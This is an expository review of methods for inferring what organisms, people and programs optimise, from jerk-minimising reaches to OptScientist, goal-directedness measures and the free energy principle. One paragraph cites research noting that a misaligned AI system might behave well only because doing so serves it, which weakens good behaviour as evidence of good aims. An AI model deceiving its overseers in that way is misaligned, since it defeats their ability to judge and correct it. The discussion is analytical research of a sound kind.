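A person can reach for a cup in many ways, but people's movements are very alike. The finger travels in a nearly straight line, and its speed rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve. *The Inactivation Principle* (2008) notes that this pattern persists when load, distance and speed change. Many researchers have therefore looked for a quantity that the movement minimises, an approach called inverse optimal control.

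One candidate is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Minimising the total squared jerk of a hand that starts and ends at rest gives

x = d(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵),

where d is the distance to the target and s is the share of the time that has passed. The top speed is 1.875 times the average. Minimising squared acceleration instead gives x = d(3s² − 2s³), with a top speed 1.5 times the average. Both curves rise and fall symmetrically, so a rough match to the data cannot decide between them.

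*A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* (2018) lists other candidates, such as the change in joint torque and the scatter of the end point, and adds that researchers have verified each only in specific settings. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) similarly object, in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, that most of the proposed costs agree with the data. They argue for a composite cost, a weighted sum of several simpler ones.

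A program can estimate the weights much as CellTarget does, by adjusting them until the best movement under those weights is as close as possible to the recorded one. Katja Mombaur and colleagues used this procedure in 2010 for the paths people take when walking to a target.

Assuming that movements minimise a mixture of two quantities can make a single measurement too easy to fit. If a hand's top speed is 1.7 times its average, minimising jerk or acceleration alone doesn't explain it, but minimising some mixture of the two will. Faster movements can test the mixture. Halving a movement's duration multiplies the total squared jerk by 32 and the total squared acceleration by 8, so jerk counts for four times as much relative to acceleration. The ratio of top speed to average speed should then move closer to 1.875, the value predicted by minimising jerk alone. If it stayed at 1.7, the mixture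 would be wrong.

*Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016) compared a cost combining arm motion, force and energy with costs based on each alone. The combined cost missed the recorded paths by 5.5 cm on average, compared with 6.2 cm for motion, 11.4 cm for force and 15.5 cm for energy. The difference between the combined cost and motion alone was not statistically significant, and a combined cost should always do at least as well on the data used to fit it, since it can give any ingredient a weight of zero. The results are good evidence against energy or force as the only cost in these movements, but they do not show that people combine costs.

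The walkers in exoskeletons, by contrast, did adjust their steps when the researchers changed which step rate used the least energy. Changing the optimum in this way is a stronger test than checking for a close fit to unaltered movements.

### Goals that change

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to the behaviour of worms and mice. Animals' goals change during the day, so a method that assumes a single reward can describe their behaviour poorly. Suppose a mouse in a maze visits a water spout on its first ten trips and its nest on the next ten. A model with one fixed reward would assign both places the same value and give each trip a probability of one half, so the probability of the whole record would be about one in a million.

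Now suppose the model allows one change of goal, and the mouse goes to its current goal 95% of the time. The record then has a probability of 36% if we know when the goal changed, or about 2% if we treat all 19 possible moments as equally likely. Even 2% is about 20,000 times the record's probability under the first model. But if the goal could change before every trip, the model would fit any record perfectly. Methods that allow changing goals therefore need a penalty for each change, and the best way to check the penalty is to test whether the model predicts trips that were not used to fit it.

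### Optimality as a prior

These studies either assume that an organism is optimal or try to test whether it is. In 2021 Wiktor Młynarski, Gašper Tkačik and colleagues proposed a statistical framework that covers both. Let θ be a trait or a set of traits and U(θ) the proposed objective. Before looking at the data, assign θ the probability

p(θ) ∝ e^(βU(θ)).

This is the Gibbs distribution again, but here it describes what we expect of the organism, not noise in its choices. If β is zero, the data alone determine the estimate. If β is very large, the organism must be at the optimum, and the theory predicts θ without any data. Values in between pull the estimate towards the optimum. We can use the data to choose the strength of this assumption by finding the β that makes the observations most probable.

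The foraging bird in the marginal value theorem example should stay 8.6 minutes on each bush. Suppose we measure an average stay of 10 minutes, with a standard error of half a minute, and that U falls with the square of the distance from 8.6. The most probable β then allows typical departures of about 1.3 minutes from the optimum, and the best estimate of the bird's true average is 9.8 minutes. If the standard error were 2 minutes, the most probable β would be infinite, which corresponds to a perfectly optimal bird. This would be very weak evidence of perfection, because a β that allows departures of 1.3 minutes would make the measurement only about 10% less probable.

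A single trait therefore gives little information about β, and the method works better with many traits that share one objective. The result also depends on the chosen U. Researchers can compare objectives by how probable each makes the data, but a high β for one does not rule out another that nobody has tried.

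## Can a program discover the form of an optimisation law?

Młynarski and Tkačik's framework shows how strongly measurements support a proposed objective, but someone has to propose it. Nearly every method so far has needed to be given either a formula for the objective or a principle such as stationary action. Afriat's inequalities need no formula, but they return a piecewise function instead of a compact law. In 2026 researchers built programs that search for the objective and the constraints without being given the form of either, as Khalili and Bouchachia had proposed in 2021.

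### Turning constraints into penalties

To learn an objective and its constraints together, a program needs to combine them in one function that it can adjust. Ma, Liang and Li (2026), in *Behavior Learning (BL)*, do this with penalties. Take the shopper with 12 euros who buys apples at 1 euro and pears at 2, and whose utility is ab. We can replace the budget with a fine of λ for each euro of overspending:

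ab − λ max(0, a + 2b − 12).

The best basket that costs m euros has a utility of m²/8. At 12 euros this is 18, and it rises at a rate of 3 per euro, which is the shadow price found earlier. A fine of 2 per euro is too small, so the shopper overspends. A fine of 4 is more than the utility the next euro adds, so the shopper stays with 6 apples and 3 pears. A penalty is exact if a finite fine gives the same answer as the constraint.

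Ma, Liang and Li rely on a 1979 theorem by Han and Mangasarian, which guarantees under certain conditions that a large enough fine exists. The guarantee is only local. In the example, m²/8 eventually grows faster than the fine, and a shopper who spends more than 20 euros again scores above 18.

Behavior Learning builds its score from blocks of the form

B(x, y) = λ₀ tanh(p₁) − λ₁ max(0, p₂) − λ₂|p₃|.

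Each p is a polynomial in the context x and the outcome y, and training sets its coefficients. The first term is the objective, where tanh levels off at 1 and so builds in diminishing returns. The second term penalises outcomes that break an inequality, such as a budget, and the third penalises departures from an equality. Outcomes follow the Gibbs distribution for this score, so breaking a constraint is unlikely but not impossible.

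A user can read one block as one optimisation problem. Larger versions, which feed the outputs of many blocks into further blocks, predicted about as well as the best conventional methods across ten standard data sets. Ma, Liang and Li also trained a single block on Boston house prices and interpreted it as a typical buyer's optimisation problem. The share of low-income residents was prominent in the budget term. Crime appeared only in the equality term, which they interpreted as the buyer's beliefs about other people.

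The researchers supplied this interpretation. The block's decision variable was the median price of homes in an area, which no buyer chooses. The researchers also prove that a large enough version can approximate any continuous distribution of outcomes that gives every outcome some probability. It could therefore fit data that no optimisation produced, so a good fit is not evidence that anything was optimised.

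### What the identifiable version guarantees

Different parameters in a neural network often give identical predictions, so nobody can tell which are right. Ma, Liang and Li designed a variant to avoid this, replacing max(0, p) with a smooth curve, ln(1 + e^p), and |p| with p². They prove that if two of these networks have the same design and compute the same score, they must have the same parameters, apart from differences such as the order of the terms. The proof assumes that different terms compute different functions and that no term is a combination of others. As data accumulate, the estimates converge to the best-fitting parameters, which are the true ones if the true process belongs to the chosen family.

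Ma, Liang and Li relax that last condition in another theorem, which lets the network grow with the data. The network's predicted probabilities then converge to the true ones even if the original family was wrong. The theorem covers only the predictions, although they describe it as recovering the true model. A different family of penalties could converge to the same predictions with a different objective and different constraints.

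The smooth penalties are also inexact. A fine proportional to the square of the overspending is almost zero for the first few cents, so the shopper always overspends a little. If the fine is ten times the square, the shopper spends about 15 cents too much.

### From a network to a formula

OptScientist, which Ma and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses Behavior Learning to learn a score and then searches for a short formula that matches it. The process has three steps:

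1. **Learn a score.** The network has 128 blocks in its first layer and one in its second. For each record, training raises the score of the observed outcome relative to the alternatives. If there are only a few possible outcomes, the program compares all of them. If the outcome can take any value in a range, it compares the observed value with 32 random ones.
2. **Force the score through one problem.** Everything the first layer computes has to pass through the single final block, which Ma and colleagues call a bottleneck. By default this block contains only an objective.
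3. **Find a formula.** The program stops training and computes the final block's value for about a thousand combinations of context and outcome. Symbolic regression then looks for a formula that reproduces these values. It keeps the simplest formula whose error is close to the lowest found, and deletes any term that depends only on the context, since that adds the same amount to every option.

Symbolic regression needs a score for every option, but each record shows only which outcome occurred, and in noisy data that is often not the best one. Trained on many records, the network gives every option a score.

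Ma and colleagues surround this core with four agents that run on a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first draws on the scientific literature to suggest variables, hypotheses and mathematical operators, and the second turns the suggestions into runs of the program. The third, a critic, compares the resulting formulas by accuracy, length and stability, restates the best ones in general terms and proposes what to try next. The fourth keeps records and decides whether to continue. The language model does not write the formulas itself.

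### Ninety-nine physics formulas

To test the core program without a language model, Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called OptFeynman from a collection of physics equations. In each of 99 equations, they chose one variable as the decision, treated the others as context and used the formula itself as the objective. One problem is to choose a distance d that maximises (T₂ − T₁)/d for two given temperatures. They simulated noisy decisions with the Gibbs distribution. The decision-maker had five options in one version of the benchmark and could choose any value within a range in the other.

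A recovered formula counted as perfect if it ranked the options in the same order as the true objective in every test context. Ma and colleagues compared OptScientist with standard machine-learning methods, ordinary symbolic regression and a language model working alone. They also included GeCCo, by Milena Rmus and colleagues, and the system Murphy (2026) describes in *Model Discovery Agent*, both of which use a language model to propose formulas.

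| Method | Contexts ranked correctly, five options | Problems ranked perfectly, five options | Contexts ranked correctly, 100 values from a range | Problems ranked perfectly, 100 values from a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptScientist | 97.1% | 88 of 99 | 86.6% | 78 of 99 |
| Behavior Learning | 80.5% | 31 | 71.9% | 14 |
| GeCCo | 71.5% | 20 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Model Discovery Agent | 70.0% | 21 | 0.2% | 0 |
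| Language model alone | 58.8% | 5 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Symbolic regression | 7.6% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |

Ma and colleagues also added random errors to the training contexts, with a standard deviation of 1% of each variable's range. OptScientist then ranked 92 of the five-option problems perfectly and 76 of the others. Errors should not help, so the rise from 88 to 92 suggests that differences of a few problems mean little.

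The results for Behavior Learning are identical to those of OptScientist's own network before the search for a formula, so comparing Behavior Learning with OptScientist shows the effect of that search. The formula ranks options much better than the network, probably because a flexible network has small bumps that swap the order of two nearly equal options, while a short formula is smooth. However, the network reproduced the probabilities more accurately when the decision could take any value.

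We can probably learn little about the other methods from the low scores in the last two columns. Eight very different methods, from random forests to language models, all ordered between 70% and 71% of pairs of options correctly. One possible explanation is that each method predicted a single value and the test ranked options by their closeness to it. If an objective rises steadily and the predicted value is 61% of the way along the range, this procedure orders about 70% of pairs correctly, however good the method is.

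The benchmark is also easier than its name suggests. Ma and colleagues list ten of the 99 objectives, and all but sin θ only rise or only fall as the decision variable increases within any one context. For these nine, the best decision is at one end of the range, and any formula that changes in the same direction as the true objective ranks every option correctly. For example, −r gives the same ranking as 1/r². The recovered formulas for all ten objectives were nevertheless correct, apart from constants that do not affect the choice. The simulated probabilities are a stricter test, because −r and 1/r² give different probabilities, and OptScientist reproduced them closely in most problems.

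An objective like the can maker's is harder to discover because its optimum lies inside the range, where two costs balance. If the ten examples are typical, OptFeynman contains few such problems.

The benchmark also does not test whether OptScientist can recover constraints, because the only limit on the simulated decisions was the range of the variable, and the final block contained only an objective. It therefore avoids the ambiguity that made the bakery's limits hard to infer.

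By default, OptScientist searches only for formulas that use addition, subtraction and multiplication, and its user adds other operators as a problem requires. An objective such as E cos θ needs a cosine. If the user relied on knowing the answer to choose the operators, the search was easier than it would be for an unknown law.

### A law of risky choice

Ma and colleagues then gave OptScientist about 510,000 choices from a 2018 competition in predicting human decisions. Each participant chose repeatedly between two gambles, A and B. OptScientist's law predicts B when the following sum is positive:

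D = 0.57E_B − 0.82E_A + 0.34L_B + 1.65c − 0.82h + 0.07(W − F).

E_A and E_B are the expected payoffs, and L_B is the lower of B's two possible payoffs. The variable c is 1 if the person chose B in the previous round, and h is 1 in every round after the first. W is the payoff the person received in the previous round, and F is the payoff they would have received from the other option. The program measures payoffs in standard deviations.

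The law predicted 82.9% of the test choices correctly. It has seven weights, but Ma and colleagues count five constants because they count repeated numbers once. They estimate that no method can do much better than 83%, since the strongest models they tried scored between 82% and 84%. Those models included a neural network and all twelve runs of the language-model systems, each of which did slightly better than OptScientist. OptScientist's advantage is that its law is short. The system also generated 6,396 tokens (words or word fragments) of language-model output, compared with 15,771 to 45,761 for the other language-model systems, excluding the computing needed to train its network and search for formulas.

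The critic agent restated the law as three mechanisms: people follow the expected reward, are reluctant to switch, and respond to rewards they missed. The formula supports the first. The second is plausible, because a previous choice of B adds about 0.8 to D and a previous choice of A subtracts about 0.8. Both effects are larger than that of raising B's expected payoff by one standard deviation, which adds 0.57.

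But people may repeat choices because they have stable tastes, rather than because switching has a cost. Suppose half the participants like safe gambles and half like risky ones. Each person would repeat their choices even if switching cost nothing, and a single law fitted to everyone would include the last choice because it indicates the person's taste. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making people start with a randomly assigned option. They would tend to keep that option if switching had a cost, but not if they only had stable tastes.

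The formula contradicts the third mechanism in half of all cases. If someone chose B and it paid more than A would have, W − F is positive and pushes them towards B again, as one would expect. If they chose A and it paid more than B would have, W − F is also positive, so the formula still pushes them towards B. The weight of 0.07 is small, so this hardly affects the predictions, but the agent described a mechanism that the law does not contain.

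Ma and colleagues' baselines did not include a rule that always repeats the last choice. That comparison would show how much of the 82.9% depends on the rewards.

### A law for the Federal Reserve

The other real data set concerns the US central bank. Ma and colleagues sorted its interest-rate decisions in 127 quarters into five classes, from a large cut to a large rise, and supplied twelve economic and financial variables. OptScientist used 90 quarters for training, 23 for choosing between formulas, and the last 14 for testing.

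Its law predicted the exact class in 11 of the 14 test quarters (78.6%) and the direction in 12 (85.7%). The best conventional methods got the exact class right in 8 quarters, and one of them got the direction right in 11. A forecaster who averages 8 correct out of 14 would still get 11 or more about 9% of the time, so getting three more quarters right is weak evidence that the law is better.

The comparison with language models is less certain still. The best language-model score, from Murphy's system, was 70.5%, which no number of correct answers out of 14 can give. All twelve language-model scores are multiples of 1/176, so Ma and colleagues appear to have scored these systems on a different set of cases.

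The law itself is long. Its eleven constants appear in a formula with 24 terms, many of them products of two variables. The critic agent summarised it as a score of the form Ny − κy², plus smaller terms, where y is the policy decision and N combines the economic conditions. It then rewrote this as

Ny − κy² = −κ(y − N/2κ)² + N²/4κ.

The last term does not depend on y, so maximising the score means bringing y as close as possible to N/2κ. The same algebra works for any score with a term in y and a negative term in y², including one for a thermostat. Ma and colleagues report as a finding that policy tracks a hidden target in this way, but the existence of a target follows from the form of the score. We can learn about the central bank only from the contents of N.

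The largest term in N is the previous quarter's change in the interest rate, with a weight of 0.94 when the variables are measured in standard deviations. Financial stress and wide credit spreads lower the target, with weights of 0.47 and 0.34, and economic growth raises it, with a weight of 0.20. Inflation does not appear, although the data included two measures of it and the central bank has a legal duty to keep prices stable. Past interest-rate changes may carry some of the same information as inflation. The law would then fail when inflation jumped before the bank had reacted, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

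Ma and colleagues also ran a version with an objective, an inequality and an equality term in the final block. The resulting law gives inflation a small weight, is shorter than the other law, and got 10 of the 14 quarters right. The program can therefore produce a law with constraints, but the test can't show whether it found the central bank's true constraints, because nobody knows what they are.

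### Language models that propose theories

Ma and colleagues warn that their approach is likely to fail when the true process is far from an optimisation problem. For example, a person who alternates between two options is following a rule, and describing this behaviour as maximising some quantity adds nothing. Several research groups have instead asked language models to write theories as short computer programs, which can express such a rule directly.

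GeCCo gives a language model a description of a psychological task and prompts it to write models of how people do the task. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, object that such systems judge these models mainly by how well they fit the data. A model can fit well by using information people didn't have when they chose, such as the reward in a later round. DisCo, their system, scrambles the later data and rejects any model whose predictions for earlier rounds change. When it finds parameters that rise and fall together across people, or that hardly vary between them, it prompts the language model to simplify the formula.

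DisCo tried 200 candidate models for each of three tasks, which tested planning, learning and memory. The score rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. DisCo scored 52.0 on memory, against 61.8 for the standard model, and 70.6 on learning, against 76.1. In both cases it did best when it started from a null model and worse when it started from the standard model, which suggests that starting from an established theory can make a search less effective.

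All these programs work from existing data. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, which uses a language model to collect new data. AutoCog starts with two theories, designs an experiment for which they predict different results, runs it, and replaces or revises the theory that did worse. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a similar system that ran experiments with people on three topics, including how they judge whether a sequence looks random.

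Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated choices between products, each rated by several experts of known reliability. Over five cycles it closely recovered standard strategies, such as following the most reliable expert who has a preference. It also recovered some unusual ones, including alternating between the options, so it was not just repeating theories from its training data. It had more trouble with going against the majority of experts, but came closer when given 20 cycles. Randomness in the choices also made recovery worse.

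They then ran AutoCog with 250 people in ten experiments. The error in its predicted choice frequencies fell from 0.093 to 0.0097 over five cycles. One of the final theories is an objective in the sense used here. In this theory, people choose the option with the largest weighted sum of ratings, where each expert's weight is their reliability raised to a power k that varies from person to person.

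Suppose an expert with reliability 0.9 recommends one product, and experts with reliabilities 0.7 and 0.6 recommend another. With k = 1 the second product wins by 1.3 to 0.9, and with k = 3 the first wins by 0.73 to 0.56. One formula therefore describes people who count recommendations, people who weigh them and people who follow the best expert. AutoCog also proposed that each extra point in a rating matters less than the one before, and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed this.

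Murphy gives the language model a smaller role, using it to propose new formulas only when the existing ones predict badly. A statistical procedure assigns each formula a probability based on the data, and the program then picks the experiment for which the probable formulas' predictions differ most. OptFeynman supplied fixed data, so the Model Discovery Agent could not choose experiments there.

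Murphy tested the system on simulated chemical reactions, where it had to find how the reaction rate depends on seven quantities, such as temperature and acidity. After 15 experiments it recovered one standard law exactly, in which the rate rises with concentration and then levels off. For a more complicated reaction it found the true law multiplied by some unnecessary factors, but its predictions were still good enough to pass.

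The Model Discovery Agent failed on a reaction whose rate is proportional to a power of the concentration and never levels off. It proposed a formula that does level off, which matches the true law only at low concentrations. A competing system passed this test by proposing a power law, but it had also proposed a power law for the complicated reaction, where its error was more than 20 times the Model Discovery Agent's.

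## How can an optimiser be told from something merely describable as one?

Ma and colleagues' program would return a formula even for data that no optimisation had produced, because any rule that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be rewritten as noisy maximisation. Let p(y|x) be the probability of outcome y in circumstances x, and define the score U(x, y) = ln p(y|x). With a noise level of 1, the Gibbs distribution for this score is p(y|x) itself. An atom with a 10% chance of decaying in the next hour can therefore be described as noisily maximising a utility that is higher for staying whole than for decaying, by ln 9, or about 2.2. This description is correct, but it doesn't rule out any possible behaviour.

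### A chooser and a coin

Suppose someone picks option A over option B 80% of the time. A logit chooser would do this if A's utility exceeded B's by ln 4 (about 1.39) times the noise level. A biased coin that lands heads 80% of the time would produce the same pattern if heads meant A. Both models give every possible sequence of choices the same probability, so even a million choices cannot distinguish them.

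Changing the payoffs distinguishes a chooser who responds to them from a biased coin. Suppose A pays 3 euros and B pays 1, the chooser's utility is proportional to money, and both the chooser and the coin pick A 80% of the time. If we swap the payoffs, the chooser should pick A only 20% of the time, while the coin still picks it 80%. If A then comes up eight times in ten, that result is 4⁶, or about 4,100, times as probable with the coin as with the chooser.

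A defender of the first account could reply that the chooser likes A for its own sake and does not care about money. The same kind of reply could explain any record of choices, so the experiment is informative only if we state in advance what the utility may depend on. The test must also be one that a non-optimiser would probably fail. Satisfying GARP is weak evidence that a shopper optimises if random shoppers would satisfy it too, and a triangle of specialists is weak evidence of optimisation if drifting species also form triangles.

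### The shorter description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating something as having goals when doing so helps to predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, and an "agent" is a goal and a procedure for pursuing it imperfectly. In the most general version, the starting weight of an explanation halves for every extra bit needed to write it down. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as the system's behaviour is observed.

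Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than the goal of reaching the ground does, because that goal does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is colder than the setting" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the setting". Described as a device, the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, while its goal is to win.

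The chooser is as ambiguous as the thermostat while the payoffs stay fixed. If the payoffs vary across many menus, "takes the better-paid option 80% of the time" still describes its behaviour in one sentence, whereas a table of responses needs an entry for every menu. But a device that compares two numbers also has a short description. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this problem. A programming language that can express any computation can describe every agent as a device by adding a program of fixed length that runs agents. Whether a system is judged to be an agent therefore depends on the language and on the observer's prior knowledge, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

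A simpler version used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent account, the triangle could aim for one of the balloons. Under the device account, it could react only to its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were more than 200 million times as probable under the device account as under the agent account. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent account was about 940 times as probable as the device account. The agent account also did better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away.

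The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so it had no goals of its own and there is no independent answer to check these verdicts against. The verdicts also depended on the list of allowed goals. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classed as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals. Because the method only compares two explanations, it can favour one even when both are poor. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although the device explanation predicted its moves about 20 times worse than rolling a four-sided die would have.

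### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a verdict. They take a proposed utility function and ask how much better it predicts a system's choices than guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, the score is

max over β of [average of ln π_β(d)] − ln(1/n),

where d is the choice made and π_β(d) is its probability under the Gibbs formula with that utility and a noise level of 1/β. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness.

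In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, equally often, and goes towards it 80% of the time. If the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β is ln 2, which reproduces the 80%. The average log-probability is then −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would get the maximum score, 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the score measures how well the cheese's position predicts the mouse's movements in either direction. Doubling the utility halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

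The mouse example already includes the equivalent of swapped payoffs, because the cheese changes sides. A mouse that turned left 80% of the time wherever the cheese was would find it half the time and score zero. With fixed payoffs, the coin and the chooser both score 0.19. If we test them equally often with the payoffs each way round, the coin scores zero and the chooser still scores 0.19.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function is allowed to describe. If these include the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. A two-headed coin, for example, would count as perfectly directed towards landing heads. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on its own text would not be very insightful. A low score can also mislead if the observer has overlooked the outcome the system pursues.

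They tested the measure on a small grid with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. An agent that always moved optimally towards a one-square goal scored 37.8 for that goal. An agent that pursued the same goal but moved randomly a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. The drop is probably so large because the Gibbs formula assigns low probability to serious mistakes, and random moves near a cliff are often serious mistakes. When a program searched for the best-fitting utility function, the second agent scored 26.1, so a different goal from its real one predicted its behaviour much better.

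### Adaptation

MacDermott and colleagues' score describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured. They built on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. If an electrician wires a thermostat's heating signal to the air conditioner, the thermostat will follow the same rule and keep cooling a cold room. A person trying to warm the room with the same miswired controls would soon press the other button.

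This test also depends on choices the observer makes. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's method requires someone to label which variables describe the workings of the environment, and that it finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse but none in an equivalent diagram without those labels. The observer also has to wait long enough. The walkers in exoskeletons did not adapt in the first 12 minutes, and *E. coli* took about 40 days to reach its predicted growth rate on glycerol. The bacteria adapted as a population, through selection, so testing a single cell for an afternoon would have missed the change.

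*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal mechanisms. The tests above partly support this, since their results depend on the candidate goals, language and variables the observer chooses. But once the observer has fixed these in advance, the result no longer depends on who runs the experiment. For example, the coin scores zero when the payoffs swap.

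Some changes of circumstance are hard to create in a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an AI system with the wrong aims may still behave well because doing so is useful to it, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable. As with fixed payoffs, two different aims lead to the same behaviour in every test. The paper also cautions that evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems is still limited and often anecdotal.

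### The free energy principle

The broadest claim of this kind comes from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) state that any "thing" that reaches a steady state away from equilibrium can be read as minimising a bound on surprise and performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference (updating beliefs by the rules of probability).

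The surprise of a state b at the thing's boundary is −ln p(b), where p(b) is the probability of that state in the long run. A fish is nearly always in water, so dry land is a surprising place for it, and fish that persist mostly avoid it. Working out the surprise exactly would mean considering every possible cause of b. Friston's free energy is easier to compute:

F = −ln p(b) + D.

D measures how far the beliefs encoded in the thing differ from those that Bayes' rule would give. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. F has the same mathematical form as thermodynamic free energy, but it is a different quantity.

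Suppose a microbe is near food 80% of the time, and its sensor is on 90% of the time near food and 10% of the time elsewhere. The sensor is then off 26% of the time, so a reading of "off" has a surprise of 1.35. If the microbe's internal state still represents an 80% chance of food, the free energy F is 1.86. Changing that belief to the correct 31% lowers F to 1.35. Swimming until the sensor comes on, and updating the belief again, lowers it to 0.30. Perception and action can both be described as lowering F.

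If a system moves partly at random and settles into a steady pattern, its average motion consists of a flow towards less surprising states and a circulating flow that leaves the surprise unchanged. For example, suppose a speck in a bowl of liquid drifts back to the centre at a rate −kx, where x is its displacement, and receives random kicks of strength Γ. In the long run its position follows a bell curve, and the surprise, −ln p, is kx²/2Γ plus a constant. Multiplying the slope of the surprise by −Γ gives −kx, the original drift. So the speck "minimises surprise", but only because we defined surprise by where the speck spends its time. This is the same step as setting U = ln p.

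To get from there to beliefs, Friston needs a boundary called a Markov blanket. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing the state inside must not help us predict the state outside. The typical internal state for a given blanket state can then stand for a belief about the typical conditions outside.

### Too narrow or too general?

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston's papers used two different definitions of the Markov blanket. One requires that inside and outside do not influence each other directly, and the other that they are statistically independent given the blanket. Neither implies the other. For example, two rooms that exchange heat only through a shared wall meet the first condition but can fail the second, because both may still be warm from a time when the wall was hotter, which leaves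 their temperatures correlated even given the wall's present temperature. They also gave counterexamples to the central theorem of Friston's 2013 paper and showed that the encoded beliefs can be arbitrarily far from the correct ones. They added that these problems do not show that the general idea is worthless.

Friston and colleagues replied that the principle covers only systems that meet both conditions, and that a gap between encoded and correct beliefs does no harm if it is the same everywhere, since a constant does not change the gradient. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant gap, and that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. Biehl and colleagues regard the later version, which uses the most likely internal state instead of the actual one, as a different proposal to which their counterexamples do not apply. But they question whether it still describes the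 internal states, because the most likely one depends only on the blanket.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how many systems meet the principle's conditions. They studied the simplest candidates, in which all influences are weak and proportional to their causes. Even in these systems, the conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases, and generally required the system and its surroundings to influence each other symmetrically. Animals rarely interact with their surroundings in that way. They also found that the average flow that the principle describes did not match how the system's typical state changed over time, because the average flow ignores the system's history. They compare this with saying that a population maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal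 will do.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) defended the principle in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. They agreed that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most likely state moves, but argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misread how surprise and free energy relate, especially where each is lowest. Their reply addresses the second objection more than the first, and does not show that the required symmetry is any more common in living things.

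The opposite complaint is that the principle is too general to test, and its defenders largely agree. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call it "(almost) tautological" and say that, like the principle of least action, it cannot be falsified as mathematics. A specific model of what a particular creature expects can be falsified. The comparison is partly fair, since least action also predicts nothing until someone supplies a Lagrangian. But a physicist can find the Lagrangian of a spring from one motion and use it to predict others, whereas the surprise of the speck in the bowl only summarises motion we have already seen.

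Whether the principle is too narrow or too general depends on how strictly the blanket is defined. If any lasting boundary counts, nearly everything qualifies. If the inside and outside must be independent given the boundary, the claim is testable. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tests it on spots of high concentration in a simulation of two reacting chemicals. The spots grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die, which makes them good candidates for a blanket.

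Pearson measured the average concentration inside and just outside about 96,000 spots, and how strongly one predicted the other. Knowing the state of a true blanket would reduce this dependence to zero. Using the concentrations at the boundary as the blanket lowered it by only 19%, and using the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised it by 73%, from 0.075 to 0.130 units of information. The flow raised it because it depends on the difference between the two sides, and knowing a difference links two quantities that might otherwise be unrelated. If we learn that one stranger is ten years older than another, for example, we can work out either one's age from the other's.

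A thicker blanket, a band of the surrounding liquid about as wide as a spot's radius, removed nearly all the dependence between the spot and whatever lay beyond the band. But a thinner band did the same for disks of liquid that contained no spot, so this separation comes from the way chemicals diffuse and is not evidence of an organism, let alone of inference.

Pearson also computed a version of Friston's free energy for the spots. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, much as one might hope to see in a living thing. It also had a correlation of 0.93 with a simple measure of how far a spot's shape was from the average shape. The equations that drive the spots contain no beliefs, so this pattern in the free energy is not evidence that the spots have any.

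These results come from one simulated system, and Pearson does not claim that no blanket exists. The simulation lacks the random noise that Friston's theory assumes. The test also uses only a single moment, and a blanket that included the boundary's recent past might do better. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) had already argued that many criticisms arise from treating blankets as static, although the boundaries of flames and organisms move. Pearson redrew each spot's boundary in every frame, so movement alone does not explain the failure.

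The spots are devices by Orseau and colleagues' standard, because two short equations with four constants predict everything they do, and a description in terms of beliefs adds length without adding accuracy. Nobody has such a short description of a brain, so a model of what an animal expects might be the shorter account of its behaviour. That model would have to keep predicting the behaviour after someone changed the animal's surroundings.
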